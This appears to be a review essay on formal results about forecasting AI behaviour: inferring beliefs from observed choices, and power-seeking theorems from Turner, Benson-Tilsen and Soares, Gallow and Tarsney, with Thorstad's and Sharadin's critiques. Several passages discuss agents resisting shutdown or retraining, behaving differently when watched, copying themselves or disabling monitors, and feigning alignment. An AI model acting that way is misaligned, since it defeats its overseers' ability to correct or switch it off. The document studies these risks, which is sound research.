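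With two possible scores, the smallest gap in favour of B is the share of patients with good blood pressure for whom B works, plus the share with good blood pressure for whom A fails, minus 1:

0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4.

The smallest gap in favour of A is

0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8.

The system might therefore prefer A by as much as 0.4 or B by as much as 0.8. Neither of the two smallest gaps is above zero, so the observer cannot exclude either treatment. The data still narrow the possibilities, because without them both of those gaps would be −1.

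Forecasts are tighter when the new condition was common in the observed data, because fewer cases then depend on what the agent imagines. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, the range of possible gaps has a width of 2[1 − *P*(*z*)], which is 1.2 when 40 per cent of patients have good blood pressure. If 90 per cent had it instead, and the treatments worked as well among them as before, the smallest gap in favour of B would be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, and the observer could rule out A. At these success rates, she can rule out A whenever more than two-thirds of the observed patients have good blood pressure.

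The theorem also implies that if the condition held in half of the observed cases or fewer, and the decisions don't affect it, she can't rule anything out, however much better one decision did. This again assumes that the agent sees no context first. The result is discouraging for AI safety, where the conditions that matter most, such as a chance to act without any oversight, may be rare in testing.

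Observing the agent in more environments helps if it is grounded in them, because the observer can use whichever data give the tightest bounds. These can include environments where experimenters have fixed part of *Z*. If the system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can never rule out any decision. In another version, the system moves to a hospital where 90 per cent of patients have *Z* = 1, for unknown reasons, and both the system and the observer know this figure. For patients with *Z* = 1, the best limits that Bellot and colleagues can prove are −0.55 in favour of B and −1 in favour of A.

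### Imperfect beliefs and a different objective

Real systems may not be perfectly grounded, and may not pursue exactly the score the observer sees. The table shows how the limits for the second-drug example change when Bellot and colleagues weaken these assumptions.

| Assumption | Smallest gap for B | Smallest gap for A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known objective | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
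| Related objective | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Objective with no known relation to the score | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the system's probabilities may differ from the true ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1. In the third, the system pursues its own idea of health, which includes at least 90 per cent of the patients who are healthy by the observed score. Bellot and colleagues also allow for an agent that only roughly maximises its objective. The observer can then rule something out only if the gap exceeds some positive threshold, rather than zero.

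The last row shows that the theorem does not help when the agent's preferences are unknown. It also makes little use of the agent's choices themselves. The agent must have tried every decision at least occasionally so that the observer can see what follows from each, but the bounds do not use how often it chose A or B. Varian assumes the consequences of each purchase are known and learns about preferences from choices, whereas Bellot and colleagues assume the preferences are known and use outcomes to limit what the agent can believe. A forecaster who knows neither what an advanced AI system wants nor how it thinks the world works has to assume at least one of them.

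Even when an agent's objective is known, some questions about its beliefs remain open. Bellot and colleagues say an agent believes a decision is fair if it expects that the patient would do equally well if they belonged to a different group, such as the other sex. They prove that observing a grounded agent's behaviour can never rule out that it believes its decisions are fair, nor show that it believes they are even approximately fair. Behaviour does put some limits on how much harm the agent believes its decisions cause.

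All of these forecasts also assume that the agent would have made the same choices if it were not observed, because an agent that takes the observer into account when choosing may reveal only what it wants the observer to believe.

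## Turner and colleagues' theorem on keeping options open

A forecaster who has no record of an AI system's choices, or doesn't trust the record, can still ask what most goals would lead the system to do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that, under certain conditions, actions that keep options open are optimal for more goals than actions that close them off. This result is directly relevant to whether AI systems would resist shutdown, which closes off nearly all options.

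### Markov decision processes

A *Markov decision process* models an agent that acts one step at a time. At each step the agent knows which of a finite number of *states* it is in and picks an *action*. The action determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a *reward*, and the agent maximises the expected value of

*R*(*s*₀) + γ*R*(*s*₁) + γ²*R*(*s*₂) + …,

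where *s*₀ is the current state, *s*₁ is the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ near 0 cares about little beyond the next step, while an agent with γ near 1 is patient. A state that the agent can never leave is *absorbing*, and models often represent shutdown as an absorbing state.

Turner and colleagues keep the states and actions fixed and treat each assignment of rewards to states as a different goal. Since the reward depends only on the state, the agent can't care how it got there. This rules out utility functions over whole histories, like those that split evenly between the two buttons.

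### Power and "most" goals

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let *V*\*(*s*) be the highest expected total the agent can get from state *s*. Then

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where the average is over some distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the rest into an average reward per step. If the rewards are independent draws from an even spread between 0 and 1, an absorbing state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to any of three absorbing states has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws.

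These figures depend on the distribution. If the only goal under consideration is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and permute its rewards among the states in every possible way. One action is optimal for "most" goals compared with another if, for every starting function, at least as many permutations strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second, so "most" allows a tie. They permute distributions of reward functions in the same way.

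### The two theorems

Call each pattern of discounted visits to states that the agent can bring about an option. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The two theorems are:

- If the options from state *s* contain a copy of the options from state *s*′, then *s* has at least as much power as *s*′ for most reward distributions.
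- If the options after action *a* contain a copy of the options after action *a*′, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking *a* or *a*′ now, then *a* is optimal for most goals, compared with *a*′.

Both hold for every discount factor. If the larger set has an extra option that is uniquely best for some goal, the reverse comparison fails.

To see why the second theorem holds, suppose that under some reward function the best option after *a*′ is worth 10 and the best after *a* is worth 8. If we swap the rewards of the paired states, the option worth 10 passes its value to its copy after *a*. Each option after *a*′ is now worth what its copy was worth before the swap, which was at most 8, so the agent prefers *a*. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions never become the same one. Every permutation that favours *a*′ therefore has its own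 partner that favours *a*, which means at least as many permutations favour *a* as favour *a*′. The proof for power uses the same pairing.

Having more options is not enough unless they include a copy of the smaller set. Suppose one door leads to outcome *a* for certain. A second door offers two gambles: a 70 per cent chance of *b* and a 30 per cent chance of *c*, or the reverse. If two of the three outcomes are worth 10 and the third is worth 0, the first door is better whenever *a* is worth 10, because neither gamble then averages more than 7. This is true in two of the three ways to assign the values, even though the second door offers more options. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their conditions hard to meet.

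### Shutdown as one outcome in four

Suppose an agent can shut down now or enter a workshop, where it must commit permanently to making maps, clocks or paperclips. The model then has four absorbing states. If their rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the agent is also patient enough that only the final state matters, shutdown is best for a quarter of the goals. Counting permutations gives the same answer, because shutdown gets the 9 in six of the 24 ways to assign rewards of 9, 6, 4 and 1.

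Patience matters because the agent has to pass through the workshop first. Measured per step, entering the workshop is worth

(1 − γ)·*R*(workshop) + γ·(highest reward among maps, clocks and paperclips).

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown beats the alternative for a fraction 1/2 − γ/4 of the goals. An agent that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) shuts down for half of the goals, and an agent with γ = 0.9 shuts down for 27.5 per cent of them.

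Making maps is also best for only a quarter of the goals, but choosing shutdown means giving up all three alternatives at once. If the agent could also shut down later, from inside the workshop, there would be no need to count goals. A patient agent would never lose by entering, because having more options is never worse.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For most reward functions, such an agent does not end up in any given absorbing state (one it can never leave) if it could reach another. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, while avoiding it leaves thousands of other outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few resemble the game's usual score.

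One action can lead to more power than another yet be optimal for fewer goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of the goals. Power averages how well the agent could do across goals, so large gains on a few goals can raise it.

### Agents that do not optimise

These theorems assume that the agent finds the best policy, which real systems rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) replace that assumption with a weaker one, that the agent's decision procedure is *retargetable*. A decision procedure takes a setting, such as a utility function, and produces a choice. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single permutation changes every setting that favours the first set into one that favours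 the second. The pairing argument then works as before. If *n* permutations do this without producing the same setting twice, at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set as the first.

In the workshop example, *n* is 3, because shutdown can swap rewards with maps, clocks or paperclips. The result can also hold for agents that don't maximise. An agent that always picks the worst outcome shuts down for a quarter of the goals. So does an agent that picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 5, because shutdown is worth that much in half of the 24 permutations and the agent picks it half the time in those. Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar result for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. But a procedure that always shuts down, whatever its setting, is not retargetable, so the theorem would not apply if developers could train a system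 to obey shutdown requests whatever else it wanted.

Training can also be retargetable, with the reward that developers choose as the setting and the trained agent's behaviour as the result. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can reach a sword outside the first room as well as the key inside it. If it stays for the key, swapping the rewards for the two items makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that advanced systems will therefore tend to seek power under most reward functions.

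The direction of the tendency depends on whether the settings assign rewards to actions or to later outcomes. The player in Montezuma's Revenge begins with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. If rewards attach to the first action itself, at least four times as many settings favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down. But if climbing down were the only way to survive, most goals about later outcomes would favour it.

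### An earlier model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reach a related conclusion without counting goals. They divide the universe into regions and assume the agent's utility is the sum of separate utilities for each region's final state. Resources make more actions possible, and the agent can move them between regions. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns everything it uses and produces something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually generate more energy than it took to build them.

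Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region. Consider its best plan among those that take no resources from that region. If adding a cheap lunch there would let the agent do better elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region, because at least one plan that does so beats all the plans that don't. If the agent does care about the region, but the difference in value between the region's best and worst states is at most *c*, the same conclusion holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*.

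Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent can destroy an ordered bit in one region and use the energy to order a disordered bit in another. If it gives ordered bits a weight of 1 where people live and 2 elsewhere, each transfer away from people gains it 1, so it continues until it runs out of ordered bits where people live or disordered bits elsewhere.

This prediction holds for all agents with additive utility of this kind, but the threat to people comes from the weights. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) points out in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that if the weights are reversed, the agent moves resources towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect even an agent that values the human region to remake it to suit its own preferences, which are unlikely to match those of the people who live there. That may be true, but it is a further assumption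 about the agent's preferences and does not follow from their theorems.

### Serving a goal and pursuing it

In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Bostrom's thesis leaves a gap between means that would serve many goals and means that many agents would pursue. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the argument for an AI catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

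Turner and colleagues' theorem partly closes the first gap. An optimal policy accounts for everything the agent cares about, so an aversion to robbery would already be part of its reward function. But an aversion shared by many agents breaks the symmetry between permutations. Suppose the workshop agent would have to overpower its operators to stay on, and doing so lowers the reward of every outcome in the workshop by 0.5. If the rewards are otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, a patient agent shuts down for about 73 per cent of the goals instead of 25 per cent.

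### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem implies at most that agents resist shutdown, which is not the claim the catastrophe argument depends on. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would also accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". In their sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, and those goals could include helping people or saving the whales. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people may close off options as well as open them.

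The best reply is that resistance to shutdown is dangerous even in an agent with no interest in ruling anyone. If a system's goals turn out to be wrong, developers expect to be able to switch it off and correct the goals. An agent that wants to keep running has a reason to stop the developers, perhaps by copying itself to other machines or disabling its monitors. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model suggests that an agent that gives people little weight will also take what they have if the gain is large enough.

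This reply describes a plausible route to disempowerment, but it adds to the theorem the premises that people would try to shut the system down, that the system could stop them, and that it gives them too little weight. Thorstad is therefore right about what the theorem proves. Turner and colleagues concede much of this, writing that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking policies would disempower other agents.

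### Dreamland

Thorstad next imagines replacing the shutdown state with a network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely among them but can never leave. Each state might be a different internal process, such as a way of counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the workshop example, it contains nine of the agent's 12 possible final states. A patient agent then goes there for three-quarters of the goals, whereas it chose shutdown for only a quarter. Yet an agent in Dreamland has no more influence on the world than one that has shut down.

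If Turner and colleagues accept the new count, developers have an easy remedy in teaching AI systems about Dreamland. If they instead answer that a sophisticated agent would see how similar the nine states are and value them alike, they are no longer just counting states but making assumptions about what the agent values. The fact that shutdown is a single state then gives no reason by itself to expect the agent to avoid it.

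A defender could reply that the remedy would require an enormous Dreamland. A capable agent could rearrange the world in a vast number of ways, and the theorem favours Dreamland only if Dreamland contains a copy of each. A second answer is more convincing, and Thorstad has some sympathy for it. If the nine states always have the same reward, Dreamland is best for a quarter of the goals, just as shutdown was.

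Turner and Tadepalli's work on Montezuma's Revenge suggests how to make that answer precise. In one version of their analysis, they attach rewards to four kinds of item, rather than to every possible screen, and permute the rewards among the items. Nine states that contained none of the items would then have the same value. For a trained AI system, the corresponding features might be whether a program works or a customer is satisfied. Such features vary among the outcomes of staying on but not among the ways of counting sheep. The counting argument therefore still works for systems that care about those features, but it now requires an assumption about what training has taught them, so the result no longer follows from complete ignorance of their goals.

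### Permuted goals and actual agents

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own goal, not on permutations of it. If the workshop agent likes shutdown best, it will shut down, even though it would choose the workshop under 18 of the 24 permutations of its goal. Those permutations matter to a forecaster only if the agent could easily have had one of them as its goal.

Thorstad denies that the count shows this. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Under most permutations of his values, he would commit one of these crimes. Adding more crimes to the list would increase that majority without making him any more likely to commit one.

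Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that counting permutations weights them all equally, and that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offered a more direct reply in 2023, by counting only the goals that fit an agent's training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out their argument. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces optimal behaviour in training. Training then does not limit the rewards of states the agent never visited. Suppose the agent enters a new situation where it can either shut down or move on to other unvisited states, including one to which it can keep returning. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping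 the rewards for shutdown and the recurring state produces one under which shutdown is not optimal, provided the agent is patient enough. The more recurring states there are, the smaller the share of goals that favour shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. Training teaches systems about general features such as theft, and it could teach them to honour shutdown requests in the same way.

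He is right that equal likelihood is implausible, but generalisation can also favour resistance. One system, for example, generalised from its training by learning to run to the right-hand end of a course instead of seeking the coin. If training constantly rewards finishing tasks and rarely includes a request to stop, a system may learn to finish its task even when asked to stop. To predict what a system has learned, a forecaster needs evidence about its training and the resulting behaviour.

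### How the count differs from the economic theorems

The forecast from Turner and colleagues' theorem depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes and weights the goals, whereas the law of demand, Topkis's theorem and Good's theorem hold for each goal separately.

The share of goals for which a patient workshop agent shuts down depends on how the modeller counts outcomes, even when the workshop stays the same. Counting brass clocks and steel clocks as separate outcomes lowers the share from a quarter to a fifth, while counting everything the agent could make as a single outcome raises it to a half. Relabelling outcomes in this way would not change the direction in which a penalty moves an agent's behaviour.

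The weights on the permutations matter just as much. Six of the 24 permutations favour shutdown and 18 favour the workshop. If training were three times as likely to produce each of the six as each of the 18, the agent would be equally likely to choose either, and any stronger bias would make shutdown the better forecast. With *n* outcomes in the workshop, the bias would have to exceed *n* to 1 for shutdown to be the better forecast. For a capable agent *n* could be enormous, but training can also select very strongly. For example, language models write grammatical sentences nearly every time, even though almost no random string of words is grammatical.

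## Randomly drawn goals in decision trees: Gallow and Tarsney

Turner and colleagues' count covers agents that collect a reward in every state they visit. Two philosophers have since drawn goals at random in a more general setting, where an agent faces a tree of decisions and chance events. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, lets the agent care about anything, including how it gets what it wants. Tarsney lets it care only about the final outcome. This difference helps explain why Gallow finds little support for Bostrom's list of convergent means and Tarsney finds more.

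### Desires drawn at random

Gallow calls each way that history could go a *world*, and gives each world a number for how well it satisfies the agent's desires. He draws these numbers at random and independently, so knowing the numbers for some worlds doesn't help predict the numbers for others. Every world's number has the same average, and is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it. The agent then maximises expected utility.

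In most of his results, each world also includes what the agent did, so having tea after opening the left door and having tea after opening the right door are different worlds with separate values.

Under these conditions, the agent is as likely to prefer action A to action B as the reverse, whatever the two actions do. This is because reflecting every number in a set of desires about the average, so that 3 above becomes 3 below, reverses the agent's preference, and the reflected desires are just as likely as the original ones. So if an agent can only stay on or shut down, with nothing left to decide afterwards, half of the possible goals lead it to prefer staying on.

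### Three biases

Biases appear when the agent has more than two options, or when one choice leads to others. Gallow derives three.

The agent tends to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose it can have one of two prizes for certain, or toss a coin between two other prizes. If all four values come from the same normal distribution, it picks each certain prize about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent. The toss is worth the average of two values, and an average is less often extreme, so it is less often the best option (and less often the worst). In general, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

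√(Σ *P*(*W*)²),

where *P*(*W*) is the probability of world *W* if the agent takes that action. This is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for the coin toss. The bias has a limit, because with *n* actions each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best. With three actions, none falls below 25 per cent.

The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it is about to choose between prizes *a* and *b*, but can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it gets whichever prize it now likes better. It therefore changes them only if it prefers getting *a* with new desires to getting either prize with its present ones. If the values of these three outcomes come from the same distribution, that happens one time in three. This tendency doesn't hold in every decision. An agent that wants only to press a certain button has no reason to protect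 that desire if pressing the button changes it.

Finally, the agent tends to keep more choices for later. Suppose it sees one of ten prizes each day, and must either take that day's prize and stop or wait for the next. Taking the first prize is best only if the agent prefers it to the other nine, so the agent waits on the first day under nine-tenths of the possible goals.

### Agents that commit to a whole plan

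How the agent plans ahead doesn't matter in the prize example, but it does in other cases. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want at each later choice and picks its first step accordingly. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best.

Suppose the agent wants only paperclips and will soon decide whether to give one up. A perfectly reliable predictor has already given it 100 paperclips if she predicted that it would give one up, and none otherwise. She will tell the agent her prediction unless it pays her 90 paperclips first. Gallow assumes here that the agent takes whichever action it would be gladdest to learn it had taken. If it doesn't know the prediction, it gives up the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has the 100. Once it knows, it keeps the paperclip, because it can't learn anything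 more from its choice. A sophisticated agent foresees this, pays 90 to stay ignorant and ends up with 9 paperclips. A resolute agent pays nothing, gives up the one paperclip as planned and ends up with 99.

The even odds between any two actions also apply to any two of a resolute agent's plans, so a plan that begins by gaining resources is no more likely to beat a given rival than to lose to it. In the comments on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft of Gallow's paper, one reader argued that most agents with random goals would still begin by gaining technology and resources. Gallow replied that there may be more plans of this kind, but that they may also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader answered that we can infer little about the agent's first step from even odds between two plans. If ten plans begin by improving technology and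 one doesn't, and all eleven are equally likely to be best, the agent begins by improving technology ten times out of eleven. The reader was right that a forecaster needs to count first steps, and Gallow's own third bias relies on such a count.

### Why the biases do not make catastrophe the default

Gallow argues that none of the three biases clearly favours harming people. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to eliminate them would depend on how they fought back, which is hard to foresee. An agent that improves its own intelligence may also leave more to chance, since it can't tell what it will choose once it is smarter.

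A bias towards more choices can work against survival. Suppose the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it survives. With at most five rounds, it has six possible plans, and five of them begin with a round of roulette. An agent that picks a plan at random, with equal probability, and sticks to it therefore has a five-in-six chance of playing the first round, although it would have only a 40 per cent chance of surviving all five. Gallow adds that other people tend to create decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer decisions.

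Gallow takes the preservation of desires more seriously, because an agent that wants to keep its desires may resist being shut down for retraining. But people might also help it get what it wants. An action can also become more likely and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion will pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they will rarely pick either.

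Tarsney points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. Neither he nor Gallow estimates this probability for a realistic decision. It would depend on what the agent would have to give up to seek power and how likely it would be to succeed.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Each of Tarsney's trees has at least three possible outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and he calls this list of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries from the first.

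Tarsney draws utility functions at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. It is *symmetric*, so every permutation of a goal is as likely as the original. It is *regular*, so it gives some probability to every region of the space of utility functions. And it gives zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent.

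A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. Each definition requires this to be true for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney considers four ways one set of lotteries can be larger than another.

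| Kind of power | How the larger set relates to the smaller one | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It contains every lottery in the smaller set and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | It extends beyond the smaller set in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | It contains a copy of the smaller set with the outcomes relabelled, and at least one more lottery | Weak |
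| Permuted interiority | It extends in every direction beyond such a copy | Strict |

### The proofs for inclusion and interiority

Suppose one position offers tea or coffee and another offers tea, coffee or water. As with menus, the agent never does worse by choosing the larger set, and if the two sets are equally good, it picks at random. It is therefore more likely to choose the larger set as long as some of the goals it might have strictly favour that set.

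The larger set contains at least one lottery that the smaller set lacks, such as water for certain. Since the agent can randomise between strategies, the smaller set has no gaps or dents, and a straight line (or a flat surface, with more outcomes) can separate it from the extra lottery. Any such line corresponds to a utility function whose expected value is higher on the extra lottery's side, so this function ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller set. Slightly different functions do so too, and regularity gives this group a positive probability. In the example, if the agent never values two drinks equally, water is its favourite for a third of the goals. For the rest it picks between the two sets at random, so it chooses the larger set two-thirds of the time.

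To illustrate interiority, suppose one position gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. Extra computing power would let the agent raise any one of them to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The even lottery then lies in the interior of the larger set of available lotteries, so the agent can move a little probability from any outcome to any other and stay within that set. Because the agent likes some outcome more than another, it strictly prefers the extra computing power, whatever its goal.

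Such an agent will also accept some risk to get the computing power. If its utilities are 1, 0 and 0, it will accept almost a one-in-three chance of ending up with a worst outcome instead. If they are 1, 1 and 0, it will accept almost a one-in-nine chance.

Tarsney suggests that these two kinds of power cover several items on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living one could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, a result closely related to Good's theorem. Money, energy and computing power may extend the set of available lotteries in every direction. But he concedes that inclusion and interiority are very demanding, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For instance, an agent that stays switched on to keep its options open may give up what a better successor would have done.

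The results also require that the agent care only about final outcomes. If it also cares which position it chose, as Gallow allows, the drinks example has five worlds instead of three outcomes. If the values of these worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the agent chooses the larger set for three-fifths of the goals and strictly prefers the smaller set for the rest. This version may be more realistic for an AI system whose developers rewarded particular conduct as well as results.

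### When the larger set contains only a copy

Like Turner and colleagues' theorem, Tarsney's permuted definitions compare sets that contain different outcomes. But permuted inclusion doesn't guarantee that the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into one of the lower ones, so going down gives more power by these definitions. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, an agent with the opposite preference goes down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

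Permuted interiority makes the agent more likely to prefer the larger set to the smaller one than the reverse. By symmetry, the agent is as likely to prefer the smaller set to its copy as the copy to the smaller set. The larger set always beats the copy by some margin, so it beats the smaller set whenever the copy does, and also for some goals that slightly favour the smaller set over the copy.

### Why no complete ranking works

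None of the four definitions ranks every pair of positions. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could predict a random agent's choices under his conditions. With three outcomes, suppose the agent has two options:

- Option one lets it remove any one outcome, leaving a probability of 1/2 for each of the others.
- Option two lets it raise any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others.

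An agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 is easy to please. Option one removes the bad outcome and so gives it an expected utility of 1, while option two gives it only 4/5. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 is hard to please. It gets 1/2 from option one and 3/5 from option two.

Now suppose the utilities are 1, *m* and 0. Option one is worth (1 + *m*)/2 and option two is worth 3/5 + *m*/5, so the agent chooses option one whenever *m* is above 1/3. Without favouring any particular outcome, a symmetric distribution can make nearly all agents easy to please, with a high *m*, or nearly all of them hard to please, with a low *m*. It can also be regular, by spreading a tiny probability over all other utility functions. So no ranking of the two options, including a tie, holds for every symmetric and regular distribution. A forecaster who knows nothing about which outcomes an agent likes can't predict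 this choice unless she knows something about the shape of its utility function.

### Absolute power

The problem shrinks when an agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power for any agent, whether easy or hard to please. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

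Suppose a third option lets the agent give any outcome a probability of 99 per cent and splits the remaining 1 per cent equally among the others. This option raises the hard-to-please agent's expected utility from 0.6 to 0.99. The easy-to-please agent would get 0.995, less than the 1 it gets from option one. This fits Tarsney's qualification that most agents will find power tempting unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very large downsides.

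If future AI agents instead face many rivals of similar strength, he expects the theory to predict much less. Seeking power would then be risky and might rule out things an agent could want, such as a quiet private life.

An agent might be averse to certain acts, including seeking power, so no kind of power would be absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no likelier to be averse to power than attracted to it. The weaker forms of convergence might therefore still hold, but he doesn't prove this.

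He also doesn't show that gaining power means taking it from others. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each then has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer to one another, which is the situation that worries AI safety researchers.

### What it means to promote a goal

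In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, we need to specify a baseline for comparison.

Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a specified alternative. Comparing the action with doing nothing doesn't always work. Suppose an applicant will get a job if he does nothing and lose it if he chases it. Doing nothing promotes his goal, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing would. Comparing an action with not taking it also fails. Suppose a letter to either the head of department or the dean would secure the job, and he would write to one if he didn't write to the other. Neither letter then raises his chances compared with not sending it.

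This weakens Bostrom's argument. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but that is alarming only if an agent must choose between the two. Acquiring extreme resources rather than moderate ones would be alarming in many situations, but it doesn't promote every goal. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. On a rival account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world match that goal more closely, and having $1 million rather than $1 doesn't do that either.

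An open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi, seems different, because more computers always help. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He adds that an agent may benefit from having extreme resources but not from trying to get them, because trying is harder and can fail in worse ways.

The objection is strong against the informal argument, but it doesn't refute Tarsney's theorems, which already compare one position with another. The gum example shows where they apply. If $1 makes the purchase certain, a lottery with more money can't be better than having $1, so interiority fails and the buyer is indifferent to the extra money. If there is a small chance of failure, an agent that wants only the gum may still have a use for more money, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips. Whether it would try to get the money depends on what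 it would lose or risk by trying, and the theorems cover that only if the modeller includes it in the tree.

### Does ignorance justify symmetry?

Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems are random, and a forecaster who knows how developers train these systems has some information about the systems' goals.

AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* shows that equal weighting can produce badly wrong predictions. The essay describes a neural network trained on 992 problems in adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems, and nearly all functions that fit the 992 get most of the rest wrong. Anyone who gave each function an equal chance would expect the network to fail on new problems, yet it learned to add. Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Other researchers have produced networks that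 do perfectly in training and no better than chance afterwards, but they had to reward the failure deliberately.

The essay mainly disputed an argument that training would often produce *schemers*, AI systems that feign good behaviour to gain power later. Carlsmith, who had set out that argument in a report, replied that the report also contained arguments that do consider the path training takes. The addition example doesn't answer those arguments. It also involves new problems of a familiar kind, whereas an AI system's first real chance to take power would be much less like its training.

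Even when training goes wrong, the results don't look like random permutations of the intended goal. Thorstad cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned to value keys because they were useful in training. Under a symmetric distribution, it would have been just as likely to value any other object.

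Thorstad also expects systems trained on vast amounts of human text to go wrong less badly than simple game-playing agents. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused, on moral grounds, to infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. This is weak evidence of how a model would act, because a model can describe the right choice and still not make it. But it suggests that such systems learn about moral considerations that randomly drawn goals would leave out.

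Symmetry also treats every pair of outcomes alike, which is the problem Dreamland raised for Turner and colleagues' count. A reader of Gallow's draft objected to his assumption of independence for the same reason. If the nine later prizes in his example differed only in colour and the agent didn't care about colour, it would wait under half of the goals instead of nine-tenths. Tarsney drops independence, but under symmetry a red cup and a blue cup are still no more likely to have similar values than a red cup and a shutdown.

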